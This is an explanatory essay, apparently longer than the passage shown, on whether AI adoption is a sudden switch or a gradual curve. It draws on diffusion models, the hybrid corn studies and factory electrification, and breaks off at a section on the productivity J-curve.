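# Whether AI adoption is a switch or a gradual curve

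## What the switch view and the curve view claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. Most people first met it as a chatbot, a program that answers requests in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022, and people have argued since about how much and how quickly AI will change things.

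In arguments about AI, one person often says that it changes everything, including work, science and perhaps who holds power, and another says that it is hype. A third replies that the internet changed a great deal, but not on any single day. Some people were booking flights online while others had never seen a web page, and shops, banks and newspapers took years to catch up.

The enthusiast and the sceptic give opposite answers, but both assume the answer is yes or no. This on/off framing treats a technology's arrival as one event that has either happened or not, ignoring how far, where and when it has arrived. Surveilled's newsletter essay *We need more serious conversations about AI* (2025) calls the public conversation "strangely binary", with one camp expecting AI to cure cancer and take us to Mars and the other expecting it to scorch the Earth and enslave us. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast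 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, described a different pair of extremes. In one, AI stalls or takes forever to spread through the economy. In the other, it improves itself, and humanity is building Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy) nanoseconds later. Amodei said he was caricaturing.

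The reply about the internet is an argument, and it has four premises:

1. Transformative technologies spread unevenly, reaching some people, firms and places years before others.
2. The internet spread that way.
3. AI is like the internet in the respects that matter.
4. So "does AI change everything?" has no useful answer until someone says who, how much and by when.

The later sections test these premises in turn. Strictly speaking, the last one is a conclusion that rests on the other three.

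Most of the technologies in question are what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the internet, which most of the economy comes to use and which lead to further inventions. There is little doubt that they spread unevenly. According to a brief by the analysis site OODA Loop on a 2025 Anthropic report, electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, and personal computers took about 20 years to spread from their first mass-market buyers in 1981 to most American homes.

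The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI is like the internet, but AI could match the internet in how much it changes without matching it in how long the change takes. There is surprising agreement about the size of the change. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint statement by two groups who disagree sharply about the long run. One group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. The other, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which classes AI with electricity and the internet. Both groups expect AI to be at least as big a deal as the internet, but they disagree about the path it will take.

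Even if the analogy with the internet failed, claims about AI adoption would still need to include who adopts it, how much and by when. If AI swept through the economy in eighteen months, it would still reach some trades before others, and anyone planning for it would still want dates. But there would no longer be grounds for the reassurance that usually comes with the internet comparison, that there will be time to adjust.

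### Four questions inside "has AI arrived?"

"Has AI arrived?" combines four questions: what AI can do, what companies have released, who uses it and how much, and what has changed as a result. Narayanan makes nearly the same division in a slide deck for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, where he distinguishes AI methods, the products companies build on them, early adoption, and the longer process of adaptation. Each question needs its own evidence. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, are evidence only of what AI can do. Wage and productivity statistics are evidence of what has changed, but they give little indication of which product caused the change.

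Deployment is making a capability available, for example by releasing a chatbot. Adoption is a person or organisation starting to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time, along with the changes in habits and organisations that accompany it. These terms come largely from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* appeared in 1962. Rogers defined adoption more strictly, as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available", according to the reference publisher EBSCO. By that standard, many people who have opened a chatbot once or twice have not adopted it.

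Breadth of use is the share of people, firms or tasks that use a technology. Depth of use is how much those users rely on it, measured for example in hours or share of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor complain in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a count of doctors who use AI groups a doctor who has software type up dictated notes with one who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The count may be accurate, but it measures breadth, and people quote it as though it measured depth.

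A parent who used ChatGPT to check a child's maths homework in early 2025 could already use OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so do better on hard sums. The parent almost certainly didn't use them, and the homework hadn't changed because of them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that hardly anyone was using these models nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think at length, so users no longer had to make that choice. In the spring of 2025, then, it was true that AI could reason through a problem, even though hardly anyone was getting reasoned answers from it.

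Deployment does behave like a switch. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon, whereas dial-up internet reached households slowly enough for them to learn it as it spread. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving like a tsunami as a cognitive bias, but they later changed their minds. Because access is instant, people must keep deciding whether to use AI for one task or another, and this feels like rapid change even when they usually decide not to.

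### The switch view

The better defenders of the switch view believe there is a threshold in what AI can do, beyond which change would be very fast. They can believe this without believing that AI is spreading quickly now.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, compares adopting AI to hiring people. Firms hire strangers all the time, though strangers are hard to vet and slow to train. He argues that an AI with human-like abilities would be easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever its other copies had learned. It would also avoid the risk of a bad hire, since a firm could run another copy of a model it had already vetted. Patel quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could fit into the economy straight away by doing whatever skilled, enterprising immigrants do. Patel's working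 definition of AGI is a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he thinks firms would gladly spend trillions of dollars a year on it.

From this he infers that slow uptake is a symptom of models that cannot yet do the job. He calls blaming it on the time technology takes to spread "cope", a comforting excuse. His judgment of the models of late 2025 will soon be out of date, but the inference does not depend on it. He thinks AI needs to learn on the job as people do, and he guessed that reaching the human level at this would take another five to ten years of piecemeal progress. He therefore expects AI's ability to improve gradually but the economy to respond suddenly.

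The immigrant comparison is right that workplaces already have a place for anything that can behave like a capable new colleague, a place no earlier technology could fill. It is weaker because some of what lets a person start work comes from outside the person, such as a licence, legal liability and permission to sign things. A skilled foreign surgeon, for example, may still wait years to operate.

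A second kind of threshold is in AI research itself. Recursive self-improvement is AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, and *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates that research. Earlier technologies offer no parallel. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The *AI 2027* forecasters still describe the progress as continuous, so their switch is a very steep part of a curve. They also allow that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before it matches top humans at everything.

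These forecasters also dispute that people would hold back from using such a system for long. Their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, first argues against the thesis that advanced AI would diffuse slowly once it exists.

### The curve view

Many readers misread Narayanan and Kapoor's word "normal" as meaning minor. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. Thompson points out that big technologies normally bring turmoil, including financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to break up or tame, lost occupations, and years of dangerous products before regulators catch up.

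The curve view is compatible with AI continuing to improve. Interest in the "normal technology" position rose after GPT-5 disappointed some people in 2025, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who proposed it, told their new sympathisers that they had misunderstood it. They argued that the effects will be slow even if abilities advance quickly, because the delays are in products, training, organisations and law. Model launches, good or bad, are therefore not evidence for or against the view. This makes it hard to refute in the short run, which is convenient for its defenders but also a weakness.

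Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Amodei also believes in a curve, but a far steeper one. He describes one fast exponential for what models can do and a second, which follows from it, for their spread through the economy. He expects that spread to be much faster than for any earlier technology, but not instant. When Patel put the "cope" charge to him, he cited Claude Code, his company's programming tool. Any developer can set it up easily, yet individual programmers and young startups adopt such products many months before a large food-sales company does, because the large company has to get them past its lawyers, security staff and compliance rules and then set them up for everyone. Amodei sells the tool and has every reason to stress how fast it spreads, so what he says about the delay is more credible than what he says about the speed.

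In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, describes the same process from the users' side, as a social matter of information and learning. In his account, a few influential people show what a tool can do, others try it, and most wait until its usefulness is obvious and well understood. He finds people's adoption of AI so far entirely ordinary, even boring. Hype gets people to experiment, but he thinks they keep only what works for them. His account covers people choosing tools, so it is less useful for the case that worries the switch camp, where the tool can do the learning.

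Change on this scale can also be hard for ordinary people to notice. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wondered in September 2026 what share of Americans will care about OpenAI solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He thinks the average American's daily life will very likely look much the same in 50 years, with similar homes, appliances and relationships, though he also expects new scientific discoveries and advanced treatments for rare diseases.

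The strongest version of the curve view denies that any threshold of ability matters much. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, AI as Normal Technology, 2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and helped end a war almost at once. It argues that people would dispute whether a given system counted as AGI, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would change nothing that day for businesses or governments. It does accept that recursive self-improvement could bring "some discontinuities in impact", even if wide diffusion stayed slower.

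### Where the two views part

Some people think the dispute is entirely about ability. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that if AI can do everything a person can do, and do it better, then almost by definition no jobs remain, and that if it cannot, some will. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a medical researcher, who runs experiments on people, counts against this view. Whether an AI could do that job on its own depends partly on whether society lets it run such experiments, which no laboratory test of the AI can determine.

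The joint statement narrows the disagreement further. Its signatories define "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, generalise, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology until such systems exist. They also agree that the result would not be normal at all if someone built and deployed these systems within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept a conditional form of the switch view, but they deny that strong AGI will arrive soon. They think AI could acquire such abilities only through long interaction with the real world, which would determine how quickly it develops.

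Whether that is right depends on how AI systems learn to handle the awkward, unusual cases that are common in real jobs. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan told the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI can learn to handle them, but that it will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks, which creates the speed limit. Cotra asked what would happen if skills transferred better from fields where data is easy to collect. An AI that became good at booking travel without thousands of supervised failures at it, for example, would have avoided the limit, and there would be little reason to expect it to take longer to learn the next job.

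## How many yes-or-no decisions add up to a curve

Adoption is nearly a switch for a single user, since a firm either pays for a new tool this month or it doesn't. A technology can still take years to spread through a population because its members can adopt at different times. Economists and sociologists have built simple models that show how these individual decisions add up, and under what conditions a population adopts at roughly the same time.

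### Users who differ from each other

Suppose a tool goes on sale to many thousands of firms, and each firm adopts it as soon as the yearly benefit covers the yearly cost, a point called the firm's adoption threshold. Benefits vary because some firms have much more paperwork than others. They follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, so about two thirds of firms would gain between 75 and 125 a year. The yearly cost starts at 150 and falls by 10 each year.

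At a cost of 150, only firms at least two standard deviations above the mean will buy, which is about 2% of them. At a cost of 140, 5% will. The table shows this share over ten years, along with two variations, one where the firms are much more alike and one where the cost falls five times as fast.

| Year | Cost, falling by 10 a year | Share adopting (spread 25) | Share adopting (spread 5) | Share adopting (spread 25, cost falling by 50 a year) |
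|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 140 | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 130 | 12% | 0% | 98% |
| 3 | 120 | 21% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 110 | 34% | 2% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 90 | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| 7 | 80 | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 70 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 60 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

With a spread of 25, adoption follows an S-curve, although each firm adopts all at once. The price cut is the same every year, but the first cut leads 3% of firms to adopt and the fifth nearly 16%, because most firms are near the middle of the bell curve.

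The speed follows from the shape of the bell. One firm in ten has a benefit more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and one in ten has a benefit more than 1.28 below it. Adoption therefore goes from 10% to 90% while the cost falls by 2.56 standard deviations:

time from 10% to 90% = 2.56 × spread ÷ yearly fall in cost

Here that is 2.56 × 25 ÷ 10, or 6.4 years. Cutting the spread to 5 gives 1.3 years. Almost no firms buy for nearly four years, and then nearly all of them buy within two. Keeping the spread at 25 but letting the cost fall by 50 a year also gives 1.3 years. In this model a switch is a steep curve, which occurs when users vary little or the cost falls very fast.

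Prices tend to fall by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, but the formula still works if both quantities are measured in doublings. Suppose one firm in six values the tool at more than twice what the typical firm does, and one in six at less than half. If the price halves every year, adoption takes about 2.6 years to go from 10% to 90%. If the price takes four years to halve, the same rise takes about ten years.

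The switch view and the curve view disagree partly about how far apart firms' thresholds lie. Patel's comparison with hiring implies that they lie close together, because a capable enough AI would be cheap to adopt almost anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on law, training and organisation implies that they lie far apart, since a hospital and a web design studio face very different costs on top of the price. The price of AI itself has been falling very fast, so a lot depends on how big those other costs are.

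### Users who copy each other

The firms in that example all know what the tool is worth to them. Real buyers often don't, and many find out from somebody who already has one. In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a model built on this idea, and forecasters still use it. If F is the share of eventual users who have adopted so far, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side is the speed at which F grows. On the right, 1 − F is the share of people who have not adopted yet, and p + qF is the rate at which each of them adopts. The number p is the influence of outside sources such as advertising, salesmen and the news, which stays constant over time. The number q sets the strength of existing users' influence, qF, which is zero when there are no users and grows with each new one.

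Marketing researchers often quote p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year as typical for consumer goods. With those values, adoption starts at 3% of the population a year. Once 8% of people have adopted, existing users win over as many newcomers as outside influence does. Growth peaks at 11% of the population a year, when F = (q − p) ÷ 2q, or 46%. This happens after ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q), or about 6.2 years. After that, each remaining person's chance of adopting keeps rising, but fewer people remain, so growth slows. Going from 10% to 90% takes about nine and a half years.

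Without outside influence, p is zero and the equation becomes dF/dt = qF(1 − F). Its solution is the logistic curve, the standard textbook S-curve, which is symmetrical around its midpoint. Adoption needs a few initial users, because in this case people adopt only by copying others.

In the Bass and logistic models, everyone is identical and the curve comes from contact between people, while in the threshold model there is no contact and the curve comes from differences between firms. Yet the curves look alike. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Griliches compared the logistic with the S-curve produced by a bell-shaped spread of thresholds and found almost no difference over the usual range of data. He chose the logistic because it was easier to fit. An S-shaped chart is therefore poor evidence about why people are adopting something. The reason matters because adoption driven by falling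 prices stops when prices stop falling, while adoption driven by users persuading each other carries on.

### Hybrid corn

Much of this field began with a study of hybrid corn, which grows from seed made by a controlled crossing of inbred plants. Farmers who plant it have to buy new seed every year because they can't usefully save their own. In the early 1940s Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, wanted to know why farmers had adopted it when they did. His research assistant, Neal Gross, interviewed 300 farmers in the Iowa communities of Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Kent Beck, a programmer who writes about how new practices spread, gives the number as 259. Ryan and Gross published the results in 1943.

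The number of farmers adopting each year formed a bell curve, and the running total formed an S-curve. Farmers mostly first heard about the seed from salesmen, but neighbours did most of the persuading. Bass's p and q later represented similar influences. The evidence is weakened by its reliance on farmers' memories of decisions that some had made more than a decade earlier. According to a later bulletin by Ryan and Gross, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, the seed left the experimental stage in about 1927 and was in near-universal use in Iowa a little over ten years later. Even so, some Iowa farmers adopted it at least ten years before others.

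The individual farmer's decision was less like a switch than the models assume. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches used Ryan's data to show that almost nobody planted a whole farm with hybrid seed the first time. Farmers tried it on a small part of their land and expanded over the following years. First-time users started with larger shares of their land only very late in the process, when everyone could see how the neighbours had done. A survey that asked "do you use hybrid corn?" would have counted a farmer with one trial field as an adopter, again confusing breadth of use with depth.

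Griliches mainly wanted to know why the curve differed from place to place. He fitted a logistic curve to the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed in 31 states, and separately in 132 smaller districts. The formula was P = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt)), where P is the percentage in year t, K is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. This summarized each place in three numbers: the start date, the speed and the ceiling. He took the start to be the date when hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling. These are some of his results, with the speeds converted into years.

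| State | Start | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

The South started late mostly because of limited supply. A hybrid bred for Iowa does badly in Georgia, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area, and Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of "a method of inventing". Seed companies went first to the places with the densest market. Hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south, because places at the same latitude have growing seasons of similar length and can often share a variety. Public research stations also made a difference. Minnesota's and Wisconsin's began early and did more than the size of their states'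 corn crops would suggest, while most of those in the South produced little of importance until the mid-1940s. Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers for being slow to accept hybrids that were not yet for sale in their area.

The speed depended on how much a farmer stood to gain. Hybrids yielded some 15–20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, so farmers gained more bushels where yields were already high and farms grew a lot of corn. Those places adopted hybrids quickly. Profit also accounted for much of the variation in the ceiling. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, use levelled off at 30–60% of the acreage, because the seed paid only on the better land or under irrigation.

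Griliches and the sociologists were partly answering different questions. He conceded that education, personality and social position affect which farmer adopts first. Across whole regions, he thought these differences mostly cancel out, leaving profit as the explanation. He also admitted that the two explanations are hard to separate, because in the United States poor corn land and poor people tended to be found in the same places.

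Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, disputes Griliches's account of why adoption began. He argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. None of the sources that Griliches cited for the 15–20% advantage examined the years of early adoption. Sutch credits the first wave to a publicity campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company. Sales then rose after the severe drought of 1936, in which one experimental hybrid visibly survived better. The seed companies spent the new income on research, which produced varieties that were better in normal years too, and the remaining farmers adopted these.

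Sutch's evidence is open to argument. It comes from field trials in Iowa, which Griliches had set aside because trial plots yielded about twice as much as ordinary farms. If Sutch is right, adoption itself helped make the product worth adopting. Neither the threshold model nor the Bass model above includes this feedback, which can make a curve much steeper than the first version of a product would suggest.

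The corn record also shows that the same adoption can look abrupt in a small population and gradual in a large one. In the fastest of Griliches's districts, the southwestern corner of Minnesota, hybrids went from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in a little over three years. Iowa as a whole went from 6% of its acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. For the whole country, Sutch gives 0.1% in 1933, about 70% roughly a decade after 1936 and 96.3% in 1960.

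### When the total does jump

In the cases so far, each new adopter has made the next one a little more likely or had no influence at all. Sometimes the influence is strong enough that the total moves suddenly or doesn't move. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

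If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker. Granovetter wrote that the model also applies to the spread of innovations, and gave the example of women in Korean villages who wait to use contraception until enough of their neighbours do.

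*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for everyone to join. At every level L, from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or below. The altered crowd fails this condition at L = 1, where only one person has a threshold of 1 or below, so the process stops after one person joins.

The jump also occurs when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter gave the 100 people normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 and varied the standard deviation. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, no more than about six people ever join, but just above it, nearly everyone does. Anyone can check this by repeatedly calculating how many people's thresholds are met by the current number of participants. With a standard deviation of 12, the crowd settles at about 4 people. With 13, the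 total grows slowly for seven rounds (3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12), then rises to 16, 23, 45, 94 and 100.

Variety has the opposite effect here from the one it had with the falling price. Similar firms adopted together as the price fell, but similar people who wait for each other may never start, because too few of them are willing to go first.

Granovetter's paper contained no test on real behaviour, but it did show that the uniform crowd is extremely fragile. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city with that spread of thresholds, more than half of them end with one rioter or none. Earlier modellers had kept the assumption that people act exactly when their threshold is reached and never otherwise. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed it, letting people join a little early or late by chance, and drop out too. The extreme sensitivity to one person largely vanished, because someone acting by chance could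 fill a gap in the thresholds. Chance also allowed some groups to take off that would otherwise have stayed stuck for lack of an instigator. The finding that take-off can be sudden therefore holds up better than the finding that one person can decide the outcome.

Technologies behave like the crowd when they have network effects, meaning that each user benefits from there being other users, as with telephones. Suppose each firm in the first table gains, on top of its own benefit, 1 more for every 1% of firms already using the tool. At a cost of 150, adoption stops at 3% of firms, but at 140 it continues until 99% have adopted. Without the network effect, the same price cut raised adoption only from 2% to 5%. If firms reconsider once a month, adoption takes about twenty months to reach half of them and only four more to reach 99%. If the network effect adds less than about 63 to each firm's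 benefit when everyone is using the tool, the curve gets steeper but doesn't jump.

Critical mass is the point past which adoption keeps spreading on its own. Below it there may be a stable low level of use, and above it a stable high one. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling, an economist who developed such models in the 1970s, emphasized that the same people with the same preferences can settle at either level. His examples included applause, bank runs and daylight saving time. A chatbot has weaker network effects than a telephone, since it is useful even to someone whose friends don't use one.

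Adoption is most clearly a switch when a law requires it. Sweden drove on the left until the morning of 3 September 1967, when all traffic moved to the right at five o'clock. Drivers could not change over gradually, because anyone who moved to the right early would have driven into oncoming traffic. Without a law, Swedes would have kept driving on the left, and over 80% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. Parliament passed the law anyway in 1963 and used the next four years to prepare new signs, junctions and buses. The preparation was therefore gradual, although drivers switched sides within minutes.

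A single decision-maker can have the same effect. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003), Rogers recounts how the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships in 1601. They stayed healthy, while scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three by the middle of the voyage. A navy physician, James Lind, showed in 1747 that oranges and lemons cured the disease. Despite this evidence, the British Navy's adoption stayed at zero until 1795, when one order introduced citrus across the whole fleet. Scurvy disappeared from its ships immediately. Merchant ships did not adopt it until 1865.

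Employers can give similar orders about AI. Lee Vinsel argues in How to Think About Technology that in such cases it is really the manager who decides to adopt it. A memo from Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, made "reflexive AI usage" a baseline expectation for staff. Beck doubts that such an expectation changes much by itself, because people who fear being seen not to use AI will make sure they are seen using it. An order can therefore quickly increase breadth of use without increasing depth.

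### Early curves and forgotten failures

These models are better at describing a finished curve than at predicting an unfinished one. Suppose two technologies are each used by 1% of the population in the first year, and both grow by the logistic formula. The first levels off at 100%, with b = 0.5, and the second at 20%, with b = 0.55. Over the next three years the first reaches 1.6%, 2.7% and 4.3%, and the second 1.7%, 2.7% and 4.3%, which is too close for a typical survey to tell apart. Ten years after the first year, the first technology is at 60% and the second at 19%.

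The ceiling hardly affects the curve until growth begins to slow, so it is hard to estimate early. In *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, Alpay and Alpay (2025) model AI tools for which early enthusiasm fades while practical usefulness grows, and they likewise conclude that the ceiling can be identified only from late data. They work mostly with artificial data, but the point is mathematical and doesn't depend on it.

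Even Griliches, who had data for most of the curve, had trouble with ceilings. He estimated them crudely, by plotting the figures on special graph paper and adjusting the ceiling until the points formed a straight line. His dissertation put the ceiling at 53% for Louisiana and 60% for Mississippi and South Carolina. Three years later, in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, he expected the South to settle at 70–80%. He explained that better hybrids or a better market for corn will raise the ceiling. Anyone who extends a curve of AI use faces the same problem more severely, because the product changes every few months.

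An S-curve isn't guaranteed either. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, argue that older models such as Bass's fit AI poorly because they treat each technology as spreading more or less on its own. In their model, the growth of one technology enlarges the market for related ones, and investors respond to demand. When investment or the spillover between technologies is too strong, the model produces irregular booms and busts. This result is theoretical and depends on the equations they chose. The model does reproduce the pattern of trading in NFTs, the digital collectibles that boomed and crashed in the early 2020s, but that market is much narrower than AI.

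A more basic problem is that most failed innovations leave no curve to study. Berkun argues in *Why Do Some Innovations Spread Slowly?* that most new ideas are never adopted, and that the examples people cite are a tiny minority of what inventors attempted. Diffusion researchers call one version of this problem pro-innovation bias. They study innovations that spread and tend to assume that those innovations should have spread.

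Rogers opened his book with a failure from the 1950s literature. In Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, a health worker named Nelida spent two years trying to persuade housewives to boil their drinking water. She visited 21 families between fifteen and twenty-five times each, and eleven families took it up. By local custom only the sick drank boiled water, and she had concentrated on women whom the others saw as sickly or as outsiders, so nobody copied them. Rogers concludes that the practice never reached critical mass.

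In its first year or two, Los Molinas would have looked much like the start of a success. Beck argues the same about AI, that early failure and early success look the same on the chart. This point also weakens the premise that transformative technologies spread unevenly over years. Historians call a technology transformative after it has spread, so the record of such technologies can show how long they took to spread, but not how likely a technology with a few per cent of users today is to become one of them.

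## Why effects arrive later than use

People can use a technology widely for years while output, jobs and institutions change little. One reason is that they may use it for only a small share of their work. If a tool makes work 25% more productive but people use it for only a tenth of a country's work, total output rises by about 2.5%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes. The other reason is that people usually start by fitting a new tool into old ways of working, where it does little good. Economists often use the electric motor as an example.

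### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove everything. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, which drove the machines through leather belts. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafting turned from morning until night, even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft stopped a whole room.

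Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they just replaced the steam engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This sometimes saved fuel, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of most products, so even halving it would have reduced total costs very little.

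In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20–25%. A few put a separate motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. Most engineers advised against this for all but the largest machines, because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Its main benefits came mostly from removing the shafts rather than from saving power. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight from one to the next. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and the rooms were brighter and cleaner.

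In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, and the manufacturers who reported were presumably the satisfied ones, so the figure is probably too high. But even a 10% gain would have been worth more than the fuel bill.

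The table gives shares of total US power capacity for driving factory machinery, using figures from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982).

| Year | Electric motors | Steam driving machines directly | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 14% |
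| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 72% |

The electric share grew by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and by 25 in the 1920s. If every new motor had brought the same gain, productivity would have grown about equally in the two decades, but it grew six times as much in the second. Devine attributes the difference to unit drive, which became the most common method only around the 1920s. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used it, so he inferred the timing from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machines.

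Unit drive took so long partly because few owners would scrap working equipment, so it was easier to introduce in new buildings. One shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product lines. Factories needed a cheap outside supply of power too. They generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57%.

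Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the history of electrification famous in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had raised measured productivity so little. *Computer and Dynamo*, a companion to his 1990 paper, drew a parallel between the computer and the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to the History News Network's account of David's argument, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

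Electrification was only one cause of the boom of the 1920s. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that David and later researchers credited it with between a quarter and a half of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) in American manufacturing between 1919 and 1929. Devine also mentions the rise of large companies run by salaried managers, which improved the flow of goods through factories in the same period.

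### How much of the delay came from rebuilding

Recent work with more detailed data complicates David's account. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied American industries county by county from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near hydroelectric plants got cheap electricity long before others did. It compared industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, both in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away.

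Near the plants, productivity rose soon after electricity reached factories. By 1920 it had grown about 10% more in these counties' power-hungry industries than in the same industries elsewhere, measured relative to low-power industries. The reorganisation came quickly too, since within ten years the power-hungry industries also had more machinery, a different mix of workers and a wider variety of occupations. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay as David. They concluded that the effects came quickly in places with cheap power, although they came slowly in the country as a whole.

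Damron's data on individual factories in North Carolina also suggest that the delay was in adoption. Only 5% of the state's cotton mills used electricity in 1905, but 83% did in 1926. Mills that electrified became more productive than those that did not. Factories that already ran on steam were more likely to switch than those that had invested in water power. Corporations switched more often than partnerships and sole owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant made switching more likely, but only within 30 km.

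Much of the apparent delay between use and effect was therefore a delay in use, for the same reasons that adoption thresholds varied in the corn belt. But I would not rule out the need to rebuild factories as a cause, since electricity was most profitable near hydropower, and some of the gains there probably came from new factories with nothing to rebuild. Damron also found that extra machinery and power explained relatively little of the gain in output per worker, and that better products and night shifts did not explain it either. Rearranged work is a plausible remaining cause, though his records list workers and power sources, not floor plans.

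### The productivity J-curve

A technology needs complementary changes in skills, processes, equipment and rules before it pays off, and these changes take money and effort. Statisticians count new equipment as investment, but they mostly miss retrained staff and better procedures, even though these are valuable to the firm for years. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this omission distorts productivity statistics.

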